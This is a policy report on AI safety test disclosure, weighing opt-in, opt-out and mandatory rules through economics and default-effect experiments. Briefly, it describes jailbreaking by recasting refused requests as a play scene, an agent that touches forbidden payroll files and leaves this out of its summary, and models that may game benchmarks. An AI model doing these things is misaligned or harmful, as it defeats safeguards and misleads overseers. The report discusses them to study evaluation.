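# Publishing AI safety test results by default or by choice: effects on what developers test and fix

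## What safety test results are, and what a disclosure default sets

AI safety testing means checking an AI model for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards. Developers do much of it themselves before they release a model, and government institutes, non-profit groups and hired auditors also do some. A safety test result is the outcome of one such check, and in most places the developer decides whether anyone outside the company sees it. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the United States, for example, has no broad legal requirement for developers to make dangerous model behaviour public if it has not yet caused concrete harm.

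A disclosure default determines what happens to a safety test result when nobody decides whether to publish it. Today, the result usually stays unpublished. If results were published unless someone intervened, the public would clearly learn more. It is much less clear whether developers would also test more or fix more, and they could conceivably test less.

### Abilities, behaviour and safeguards

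Most evaluations look at a model's capabilities, its alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) or its safeguards, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guidance post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The three types of evaluation produce different kinds of results.

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do. For example, an evaluator might give a model and a group of working virologists the same 50 questions about laboratory work with viruses. If the virologists average 20 correct answers and the model gets 30, its answers are accurate enough to help someone building a weapon, even though the model has not malfunctioned.

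In a behaviour test, the evaluator watches what a model does when it has a choice. For example, the model works as an agent in a simulated company and is told to reorganise a database without touching the payroll files, but the quickest method involves touching them. Over 200 runs, the evaluator counts how often the model uses that method and how often its closing summary doesn't mention it.

In a safeguard test, the evaluator takes requests that the model normally refuses, such as how to stalk a former partner, and rewrites each as a scene in a play. A prompt written to get around a refusal like this is called a jailbreak. The test measures how many of the rewritten requests get a usable answer.

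The fix depends on what the test found. A developer can retrain a model that tampers with payroll files or block a known jailbreak. Developers rarely want to remove a model's knowledge of virology, so they usually respond to a worrying capability result by strengthening safeguards, which then need their own tests.

### Computing a vulnerability score

A vulnerability score measures how often, or how easily, a model's safeguards fail under attack. The most common is the attack success rate. To measure it, a tester disguises each of a set of harmful requests with a jailbreak and sends it to the model. A judge, either a person or another AI model, then marks each answer as a success or failure for the attacker. If 30 of 200 requests succeed, the attack success rate is 15%.

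That figure depends heavily on how many tries the tester allows. If a model gives way to a request with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1%, that is 1% with one try and 98% with 392. The number 392 comes from a real comparison that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) analyzed in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An earlier research team had reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival one, but it used the best of 392 sampled answers to each request for its own attack and only one answer for the rival.

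The judge can also distort the score. Chouldechova and colleagues constructed an example in which two models' safeguards each fail half the time and a judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. The judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two models, so one scores 46% and the other 60%. Chance also affects scores. ISED calculates that a score of 83 out of 100 on a test has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a competitor that scores 87 may be no better.

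Other scores avoid some of these problems. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, measures how much an attack increases unsafe answers. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download), first in plain form and then in disguise. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has instead timed how long its own experts take to find a jailbreak. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they took 10 minutes to find a general-purpose jailbreak for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so an attack success rate would have missed most of the difference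 in how hard the systems were to break.

### Model reports

Most of the safety test results that developers publish appear in model reports, also called model cards or system cards. A model report is the developer's own document describing a new model and the tests that informed its release. Government institutes also publish their own results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) found little consistency in the details that model reports give, and proposed a reporting checklist for tests of chemical and biological knowledge.

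Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied that checklist to three of the more detailed reports of spring 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in full or in part. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question. The missing details can matter a good deal. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave a score of 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1, so a reader would have concluded that o3 knew no more virology than o1. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, with one right answer to pick. When the test's makers ran the harder version, which they recommended only after OpenAI's report was out, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

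Some results come from a third-party evaluator, an organisation other than the developer that tests the model. The developer controls the evaluator's access, which limits its independence. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observed in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. Better access can help them find problems quickly. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that in March 2026 one staff member of the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

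### Who learns what, and when

Disclosing safety results means different things depending on who receives them. Anthropic's policy, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes it, promises summaries to the public and also shares results with government, staff and the board. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes one version in which only government receives the results, and another in which rival developers receive them with the company's name removed. Customers and insurers may want them too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) combines a structured public statement for every evaluation, the full record for a regulator or court that needs it, and anonymous findings about recurring failures.

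A rule that makes results public by default need not require developers to publish working attacks, because the amount of detail is a separate choice. A developer can publish a grade, a score, or the test items themselves. If the items include working jailbreaks, attackers can use them. Published questions also tend to end up in the training data of later models, which then do well because they have seen the answers. MLCommons therefore publishes overall scores, withholds the prompts, and keeps the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show sensitive details to an independent body, which then vouches for them in the model report. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Canadian post as a case for "maximum transparency", but even that post tells evaluators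 to keep jailbreak methods from the public.

What people can do about a result depends on when they learn of it. A bad result can delay the launch if it is disclosed before release, but at release it can only inform users. Specific weaknesses can also be handled through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and the public after a fix or a deadline. This suits a model that runs on the developer's own computers but suits open-weight models badly, because the developer cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a template for reporting evaluations that includes a timeline from test to publication, showing who received the results at each stage.

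### From opt-in to a duty to publish

A disclosure default determines whether anyone has to act for a result to stay private. Under opt-in disclosure, results stay private unless the developer chooses to publish them. Under "public by default", results are published unless someone acts to withhold them. This report calls public by default "opt-out" when a developer can withhold results without disclosing that it did so, and "visible refusal" when its decision to withhold them becomes public.

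| Rule | What keeps a result private | What outsiders then see | Does it require a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in disclosure | Nobody does anything | Nothing | No |
| Opt-out | The developer withdraws the result | A gap, which could also mean that no test took place | No |
| Visible refusal | The developer declines on the record | The fact that it declined | No |
| Duty to publish | The developer uses an exemption or breaks the rule | Nothing, unless an enforcer steps in | No |
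| Duty to test | Depends on a separate rule about publication | Depends on that rule | Yes |

The gap in the opt-out row matters because of what economists call unraveling. Readers take silence as a bad sign, so developers with decent results publish to escape suspicion. This makes the remaining silence look worse, until only the worst performers keep quiet. Readers can draw that inference only if they know there was a result to hide, which they learn from a visible refusal but have to guess under quiet opt-out. One option that Charnock and colleagues list for assessments inside a developer's offices is to state publicly only that the review occurred, which gives readers much the same clue without any findings.

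A duty to publish requires a developer to disclose whatever it has tested, but does not by itself require any test. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to disclose how they assess certain grave risks. A duty to test requires certain tests, regardless of who sees the results. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers both to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law. The audit checks compliance, which is not quite the same as testing a model.

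*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House in December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of that month. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish or for their findings to be published.

### Tests, repairs and reports

A disclosure rule could change which tests developers run, which flaws they fix and which results they report. Reporting is the easiest of these to count, since anyone can collect model reports and tally their contents, but it is a poor measure of what developers test and fix.

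A hypothetical developer runs ten tests on each model. It publishes the six good results and leaves out the four bad ones, which is selective reporting. If it is then required to publish every result and keeps running the same tests, its published results rise from six to ten, though its testing has not changed. If it instead drops two tests it expects to fail, its published results still rise, from six to eight, while its testing falls by a fifth. Counting published results would therefore suggest progress in both cases, but it would not show whether anyone fixed the flaws behind the four bad results.

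A developer that publishes no safety test results may still have tested its models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) acknowledges that those firms could have tested in private.

A developer can also keep the number of tests constant and make them easier. A failed evaluation may hurt a company's reputation, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that this could give companies a reason to make evaluations less rigorous. Even an honest clean result is sometimes weak evidence. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how much a reader learns when a model gets through 520 test prompts without one harmful answer. If the reader initially thinks the model is equally likely to fail once in 100 prompts or once in 200, the clean result cuts the probability of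 the higher failure rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are once in 1,000 and once in 2,000, that probability falls only to about 44%. A developer could therefore publish a long run of clean results from which readers learn little about rare and catastrophic failures.

It is even harder for outsiders to tell whether a developer has fixed a weakness, because a score can improve while the weakness remains. Critics call the general pattern "safetywashing", meaning disclosure that creates an appearance of safety without much of the substance. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) takes this risk seriously, though it argues for fuller model reports. Companies publish alignment scores, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models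 to game the benchmarks. Safeguard scores are also hard to interpret. Three of the larger models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. These models may be robust, or they may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. Retesting with attacks the developer has never seen is a better check on a repair, and MLCommons keeps its attack set private partly so that developers cannot tune their models to it.

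## Economic theory: when silence gives a developer away, and when publication discourages testing

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what sellers reveal about their products when disclosure is voluntary. They first concluded that sellers would reveal almost everything, because buyers would assume the worst about any seller that stayed silent, a process called unraveling. If so, a duty to publish would be pointless. Later work took into account that a seller has to run a test before it has anything to reveal, and found that a duty to publish can reduce testing. This literature isn't about AI, and some of its assumptions fit AI badly, but it gives the clearest account of how a disclosure rule could change what developers test and fix.

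### How silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can withhold the number of apples but cannot lie about it. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. By the same logic, the buyer concludes that the box is empty if the seller gives no number.

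The argument works the same way for safety test results. Suppose five developers have each tested a model, and buyers who knew the results would pay 100, 85, 70, 55 and 40 for the five models. Buyers know these values but not which model has which. Publishing is free, and nobody can fake a result. If all five developers stay silent, buyers pay the average, 70, for each model. The developers whose models are worth 100 and 85 would get more by publishing, so they publish. The average of the remaining three is 55, so the developer whose model is worth 70 publishes too, and so on.

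| Models still silent | What buyers pay for a silent model | Who now gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 85, 70, 55, 40 | 70 | 100 and 85 |
| 70, 55, 40 | 55 | 70 |
| 55, 40 | 47.5 | 55 |
| 40 | 40 | Nobody |

The last developer can stay silent but gains nothing by it, since buyers have already worked out its test result. The steps don't have to happen one after another, because developers and buyers who can follow the reasoning go straight to the outcome in the last row.

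Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist, who has no competitors to stand out from, and whose customers will never buy again. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has many separate pieces of data and can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman's best policy is to disclose everything.

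Both results need strong assumptions. The seller must know the product's quality, buyers must know that the seller knows it, and the seller's claim must be specific enough to check. Grossman's example of a claim that is too vague is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and "our model is safe" has the same problem. Where quality is hard to check but breakdowns are easy to see, Grossman argued, a warranty can reveal quality instead, because a seller who offers less than a full one shows that its quality is low. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, doubt that warranties can do this in general, because buyers worry about many possible defects and a promise broad enough to cover them all would expose the seller to risks it may be badly placed to bear.

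Milgrom's assumption is even harder to meet. Full disclosure requires that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," but it is much harder for a developer to prove that it has no other results than to prove that it obtained a particular one.

### What stops the unraveling

Publishing usually costs something, because it takes staff time and may show attackers where to look or tell rivals how a system works. If it costs 20, the developer with the model worth 100 still publishes. The average value of the silent models then drops to 62.5, so the developer with 85 publishes too, since it nets 65. That lowers the average to 55. The developer with 70 would net only 50 by publishing, so it stays silent, and three models remain hidden. Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) developed this kind of argument. Gilson, in *Value Creation by Business Lawyers*, summarises Verrecchia's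 version, in which silence becomes a noisy signal because it may mean either bad news or just that disclosure is expensive. Gilson thinks this matters less when the two sides bargain face to face and can sign a confidentiality agreement. A large corporate customer might therefore see an AI developer's results even though the public never does.

More competition doesn't necessarily increase disclosure. In *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, Levin, Peck and Ye (2005) found that when disclosure is costly, a monopolist can be expected to disclose more than two competing firms would. In both kinds of market, firms disclosed less than was best for consumers but more than was best for consumers and firms combined, since disclosure uses up resources.

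Silence is also safer when a developer might have no result, as Dye pointed out in 1985. Suppose that only half of all developers have tested, and that the tested models are spread evenly over the same five values. An untested model is worth the average, 70. The developers with results of 100, 85 and 70 publish. Most models without published results are then untested, so buyers pay about 64 for one. A developer that knows its model is worth 40 therefore earns 24 more by staying silent than by publishing.

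Milgrom analysed a buyer who can take in only a certain number of results, and found that the salesman shows that buyer the best ones. If readers see six results and know that the developer ran ten tests, they can at least conclude that the other four results are no better than the worst of the six. They can't conclude this without knowing how many tests the developer ran. Some readers may not think about missing results at all, and experiments have measured how common such readers are.

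In these theories, the default itself has no effect. A rational, self-interested developer publishes the same results whether it must opt in to publication or can withdraw results quietly and without effort. If a default matters, it must be because withdrawing results takes effort or attracts attention, or because people interpret missing results differently when publication is the norm.

### When the developer decides whether to test

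In the next example, unlike the earlier ones, the developer chooses whether to test its model. The model is sound with probability 0.7 and flawed with probability 0.3, and a test that costs 5 reveals which it is. A sound model is worth 100 to buyers and a flawed one 40. Buyers pay what they believe the model is worth, so they pay 82 for a model that nobody has tested (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40). The developer cares only about its revenue minus its costs.

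We assume for now that nobody can repair the flaw. If developers must publish their test results and buyers can see who did not test, a developer that tests gets either 100 or 40, for an average of 82. The test costs 5, which leaves 77. A developer that doesn't test gets 82, so nobody tests.

Under opt-in disclosure, buyers can't tell an untested model from one with a hidden bad result. Suppose they start by paying 82 for any model with no published result. A developer that skips the test gets 82, while one that tests, publishing a good result and hiding a bad one, averages 89.6 after the cost of the test (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 82 − 5). Every developer therefore tests. Once buyers realise this, they infer that a developer with no published result has found a flaw, and they pay only 40 for its model. Skipping the test now brings in 40, while testing averages 77, so every developer still tests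 and is on average 5 worse off than if nobody had.

Developers therefore test more when they may hide results than when they must publish them. This doesn't depend much on the price of the test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied the case in which testing is free. In the example, if the developer had to publish the result, a free test would bring it 82 on average, the same as without testing, so it would still have no reason to test.

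More testing isn't always better, though. When nobody can repair the flaw and buyers would buy the model either way, the test only changes who pays what. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) distinguished information like this, which gives only foreknowledge, from information that can raise the value of the thing sold. He concluded that sellers have too strong an incentive to investigate when disclosure is voluntary, and that requiring them to disclose is socially desirable.

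Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reached a more mixed conclusion. They proved that either rule can leave society better off, but couldn't find a simple condition that separates the two cases. In their analysis, each firm makes a different product and can learn how much harm it causes, at a cost that varies from firm to firm. Buyers see neither the harm nor whether the firm knows about it. A test is worth more to a firm under voluntary disclosure because the firm can hide a bad result, and because buyers suspect every silent firm, including those that never tested. More firms therefore test, and buyers see more good results, but the bad results stay hidden. Under mandatory disclosure, fewer firms test, but buyers see every result and don't wrongly suspect firms that never tested. In a simple case with a straight-line demand curve, a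 firm's own gain from testing under mandatory disclosure is half of society's gain, so too few firms test.

*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that a seller with a duty to disclose can escape liability either by disclosing or by never acquiring the information.

### Lists of tests and lists of results

In *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009) applied the same reasoning to drug companies, and the policies they considered resemble those now available for AI. A company can pay for a clinical trial, which may show that its drug is good or bad, or may be inconclusive. A registry lists the trials that companies have started, and a results database records what the trials found.

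They predicted that companies would ignore a voluntary registry. A company that runs an unregistered trial and gets a bad result looks the same as one that never ran a trial, so it has no reason to register. A compulsory registry makes every trial visible, but it also lets a company prove that it ran none. Avoiding trials becomes safer, so companies run fewer. Adding a voluntary results database to the compulsory registry leads companies to publish every result, because everyone can see which trials have no published result and will assume those results were bad. The effect is much the same as when outsiders can see a company refuse to publish. Companies still run fewer trials than they would with no rules, but more than they would with a compulsory registry alone. This counts against announcing that an AI model has been reviewed but not publishing the findings.

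In Dahm and colleagues' analysis, the best rule is a voluntary database with no registry, provided that readers are sceptical. Sceptical readers treat a company with no posted results as one with a bad result, which gives it a strong reason to run a trial and post what it finds. The database alone changes nothing if readers are naive, meaning that they don't suspect a hidden trial but do draw the right conclusion when they see that a particular trial took place. A registry makes these readers suspicious, but society then has to choose between more trials and fuller reports of fewer trials. Dahm and colleagues lean towards fuller reports, with reservations, because the trials that the rules discourage are mostly of drugs whose quality is already fairly clear.

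Their analysis also explains the example's stark result. With full transparency, a company runs a trial only if its profits rise more than in proportion to its reputation. In the example, revenue rises exactly in proportion, so the expected gain from a good result only offsets the expected loss from a bad one, and even a small testing cost makes testing less profitable than not testing. If a model with a published clean result could win whole markets and bring in 120 rather than 100, testing would yield 91 and developers would test even under a duty to publish. Dahm and colleagues think the drug market is like this, since the most successful tenth of new drugs earned about half of the total value. Whether safety results can give an AI developer that kind of advantage is an open question, though capability results seem more likely to.

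### When the developer can repair the flaw

The example changes if developers can repair flaws, because a test can then lead to a better model. Suppose a repair costs 42 and turns a flawed model into a sound one. Under a duty to publish, a developer that finds a flaw can sell the model as it is for 40, or repair it and keep 58 (100 − 42), so it repairs. Testing then yields 82.4 on average (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 58 − 5), slightly more than the 82 for an untested model, so developers both test and repair.

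Opt-in disclosure gives the same outcome if every buyer is sceptical, since silence is worth 40 to the developer and repair is worth 58. But suppose half of the buyers are credulous, meaning they infer nothing from silence and pay 82 for a model with no published results. The other half pay 40, so silence brings in 61 on average, which is more than repair. The developer still tests, because it wants to publish a good result if it gets one, but it neither discloses nor fixes any flaw it finds. With these numbers, silence is worth more than repair once more than about 43% of buyers are credulous.

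If the repair costs 45 instead of 42, the duty to publish no longer leads developers to test. Testing now yields 81.5, less than the 82 from not testing, so three models in ten are sold with an undetected flaw. Adding a duty to test solves this. The developer has to pay for the test anyway, so when it finds a flaw, it repairs it and gets 55 rather than publishing the flaw and getting 40. If the developer has to test but not publish, it still repairs the flaw when buyers are sceptical. If half of them are credulous, it would again prefer to hide the flaw and collect 61.

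| Rule | No repair possible | Repair costs 42 | Repair costs 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish, buyers see who tested | No test | Test and repair | No test |
| Opt-in, all buyers sceptical | Test, flaw stays | Test and repair | Test and repair |
| Opt-in, half the buyers credulous | Test, flaw stays | Test, flaw stays | Test, flaw stays |
| Duty to test and to publish | Test, flaw stays | Test and repair | Test and repair |

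Opt-in disclosure with sceptical buyers does surprisingly well in this table, because developers repair every repairable flaw without any legal duty. This depends on the buyers' scepticism, and the row below shows that the same rule does badly when half of them are credulous. Visible refusal works like the duty to publish, as long as a recorded refusal makes credulous buyers suspicious. It removes the reward for hiding a flaw, but it also lets a developer show that it has no result to withhold.

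The example also assumes that a developer knows no more than its buyers before it tests. Bar-Gill and Porat dropped that assumption, using the example of a homeowner who suspects, after ten years in the house, that there is water under the foundations. If owners must give the buyer any survey report, those with better-than-average houses pay for surveys to set their houses apart. Owners with reason to worry, who most need a survey, skip it, and buyers take their houses for average.

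This can happen in the example with repair at 45. Suppose a few developers privately think their model has only a 50% chance of being sound. Untested, it is really worth 70. Testing it and repairing any flaw would raise that to 72.5 after costs. But buyers, who don't know about these doubts, will pay 82 for it untested, so these developers don't test it.

Bar-Gill and Porat found that a duty to disclose is still the better rule in their basic case, where only the buyer can make repairs. Voluntary disclosure can do better when the seller can repair before the sale, which is closer to an AI developer's position. They proposed a compromise in which the seller must disclose what it found, but only after the contract is signed. This discourages testing less than disclosure before the sale does, and the buyer still learns about the problem in time to deal with it. An AI equivalent would be a rule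 requiring developers to publish results some months after release, but people would use the flawed model in the meantime.

### Harm to people outside the sale

The theory so far applies when a flaw harms the buyer. But if a jailbreak lets someone get help with a fraud or a weapon, the victim is usually not the developer's customer, and the price of the model doesn't reflect the harm.

Suppose that each flawed model also does 30 worth of damage to outsiders. When repair costs 45, a developer saves 0.5 per model by not testing, but the expected damage to outsiders from an untested model is 9. A duty to test is then clearly worth having, and it would be even if each flawed model did only 2 worth of damage. Without any harm to outsiders, the duty would be slightly wasteful.

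Even a duty to test and publish can leave a flaw unrepaired when the repair would be worth more than it costs. If repair costs 70, the developer publishes the flaw and sells the model for 40, because repairing it and selling it for 100 would leave only 30. Yet the repair would have saved buyers 60 and outsiders 30, a total of 90. No disclosure rule gets this flaw repaired, because the developer earns only what buyers will pay, and they won't pay to prevent harm to outsiders.

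Legal liability can give a developer a reason to test its model and repair flaws. Polinsky and Shavell found that if firms must pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they were careless, the choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure makes no difference. Buyers expect compensation, so they no longer care about the test results, while the firm cares a great deal. If firms pay only when they were careless, the earlier conclusions still hold, because firms take just enough care to avoid paying. The analysis covers harm to customers, but it extends easily to the outsiders in the example. A developer that had to pay for the whole loss of 90 would test its model and repair any flaw, even if the repair cost 70. This requires courts that can trace the harm to the model and a developer that can afford to pay, and both are doubtful for the worst harms from AI.

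Tests for dangerous capabilities are an extreme case. A model that knows a lot of virology may be worth as much to buyers as one that doesn't, or more. If buyers would pay 100 either way, the developer loses nothing by staying silent and loses 5 by testing, so unraveling never starts. Any pressure to run such tests has to come from somebody other than buyers, such as regulators, insurers or the developer's own staff, or from a duty to test.

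### Effort moves to what gets measured

The developer in the example has one flaw and one test that reliably finds it. Real developers divide their effort among many kinds of safety work, and published scores cover only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained that rewarding only part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. In their leading example, teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may work harder, but they may also drop creative thinking and writing in favour of what is tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test. Test questions that leak into an AI model's training data can similarly raise its score without making it safer.

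For an AI developer, the measured task might be lowering a published vulnerability score, and the unmeasured one might be looking for failures that no benchmark covers. Leaving aside the risk that scores vary by luck, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward on the measured task comes down to

reward = B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one, and d is how much unmeasured effort is lost for each extra unit of measured effort. If an hour on the score is worth 3, an hour on unknown failures is worth 4, and each extra hour on the score takes half an hour from the other work, the best reward is 1. That is a third of what it would be if the two didn't compete. If it takes a full hour, the answer is −1, and rewarding the score does harm. When the two kinds of work draw on the same pool of time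 and the unmeasured one is essential, Holmstrom and Milgrom proved, the best policy is a fixed wage with no bonus at all.

Publication works like a bonus when customers and journalists reward good scores. Publishing one score could therefore make a model less safe overall, even if the score is accurate and improves every year. The effect depends heavily on d. If looking for unknown failures also helps a team lower its score, d is negative and publication is more useful. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another remedy, which is to give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. A developer could have one team work on benchmark scores and another team, which isn't judged by those scores, look for unknown failures.

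A duty to test has the same difficulty, because someone must specify the test. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples from American product rules: bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for poisonous smoke. Letting developers choose the test has a different drawback. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that when sellers choose the test, pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a regulator could do better by raising the standard for a pass. A pass/fail safety test would not distinguish a model that barely passes from one that is very hard to break.

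### Which conditions can be checked for AI

In the theory, which disclosure rule is best depends on a specific set of facts, and outsiders can observe some of these much better than others.

| What the choice depends on | Which rule it favours | What outsiders can observe for AI |
|---|---|---|
| How many readers treat silence as bad news | Opt-in if nearly all do, a duty to publish or visible refusal if many don't | Experiments can estimate it |
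| Whether anyone can tell that a test took place | Visible refusal and a duty to publish need this | Tests by outside evaluators, but rarely tests inside the company |
| Whether testing and repair pay for themselves | A duty to publish if they do, a duty to test if they don't | Evaluators know what their own tests cost, but mostly only developers know what repairs cost |
| How much harm falls on outsiders | A duty to test or liability if it is large | Common harms in part, rare catastrophes hardly at all |
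| How much safety work the scores capture | Publishing scores if they capture most of it | The scores, but not the work they leave out |

Whether anyone can tell that a test took place probably matters most, because a duty to publish does little if a developer with a bad result can claim that it never tested. Polinsky and Shavell noticed a tension in their own assumptions that a private auditor cannot certify that a firm has no hidden results, but that the state can find out through subpoenas and testimony under oath. For AI, this suggests that a duty to publish needs an enforcer with such powers, or else has to start with tests by third-party evaluators, who know which tests they ran.

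The costs are harder to measure. In the example, a duty to publish gets flaws fixed when repair costs 42, but stops developers from looking for them when it costs 45. Nobody outside a developer can currently estimate the cost of a repair that closely, and a developer that opposes a rule has a reason to exaggerate it. It is easier to find out how people interpret silence, and the example gives a rough threshold for comparison. Opt-in disclosure leaves flaws in place once more than 43% of buyers are credulous if repair costs 42, or more than 36% if it costs 45.

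## Laboratory and field experiments on defaults and on how people read silence

In the theory, a default makes no difference to a rational developer, and opt-in disclosure works well as long as nearly all readers treat silence as bad news. But in experiments, people often keep a preselected option, though probably less often than the famous studies suggest, and many are too trusting when someone withholds information. These studies mostly looked at individuals making choices for themselves, such as employees joining a pension plan. An AI company has lawyers and a lot of money at stake, so it may behave quite differently.

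### Pensions and organ donors

One of the best-known results on defaults comes from a before-and-after study, not an experiment. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically but let them leave it. About 86% took part under the new rule, compared with about 50% when employees had to sign up, according to *The Limits of Defaults* (2021).

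A comparison like this can't rule out that something else changed at the company at the same time. But Madrian and Shea also found that many automatically enrolled employees kept the company's preselected contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. It is hard to think of another change that would have made so many people end up with that combination.

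In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein ran an online experiment on organ donation with 161 people. Participants imagined they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be donors. When the state's default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% agreed.

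The third group, which had to choose, matters most for disclosure rules. Its consent rate was almost as high as when donation was the default, and 37 points higher than under the opt-in rule. A rule that made developers decide on the record whether to publish each result might therefore achieve much of what a public default would. The comparison is limited because most Americans approve of organ donation, so the opt-in rule was holding them back from something they favoured, whereas developers don't generally favour publishing their bad results.

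Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In four opt-in countries, between 4% and 28% of people had consented to donate, while in seven opt-out countries between 86% and nearly 100% counted as consenting. Actual donations differed much less. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out rule raised the number of donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, an increase of about 16%.

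The default directly changes the donor register, but a transplant also needs a family that doesn't object, a suitable patient and a hospital that can do the operation. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of this research, therefore treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in hospitals' ability to obtain and transplant organs. Similarly, a default of publishing safety test results could fill a public database fairly quickly, but fixing the flaws takes engineers, time and an incentive.

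### Why people keep the default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out choices, covering 73,675 people. On average, the opt-out version raised take-up of the preselected option by 0.68 standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points. The results varied widely. The opt-out version significantly raised take-up in 46 comparisons, made no significant difference in ten, and lowered it in two.

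Earlier researchers had proposed three explanations for default effects. Keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. People may also see the default as a recommendation from whoever designed the choice, which psychologists call endorsement. Or they may treat it as their starting point, so giving it up feels like a loss.

To test these explanations, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design was likely to involve each one. Each one-point increase in the endorsement rating, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with an effect about 0.32 standard deviations larger. Effects were also about 0.31 standard deviations larger in studies where the default served as a starting point, but effort made no measurable difference.

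Effort may still matter, because the studies hardly varied it, whereas governments sometimes do. Chile, for example, first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. The coders' ratings were also rough, and most of the variation between studies remained unexplained.

Endorsement also depends on trust. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever set them.

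### How much publication bias inflates the effect

All of these averages come from studies that researchers chose to make available, and journals prefer studies that found an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing results and concluded that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. A statistical correction for the missing studies raised their average from 0.68 to 0.80. They urged caution about these checks because the studies' results varied so much.

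Researchers disagree more sharply about nudges in general, which are small changes in how choices are presented, such as setting a default. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues averaged 447 effects from 212 publications and got 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many unfavourable results went unpublished, and the average fell to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used a different correction and got an average of about zero.

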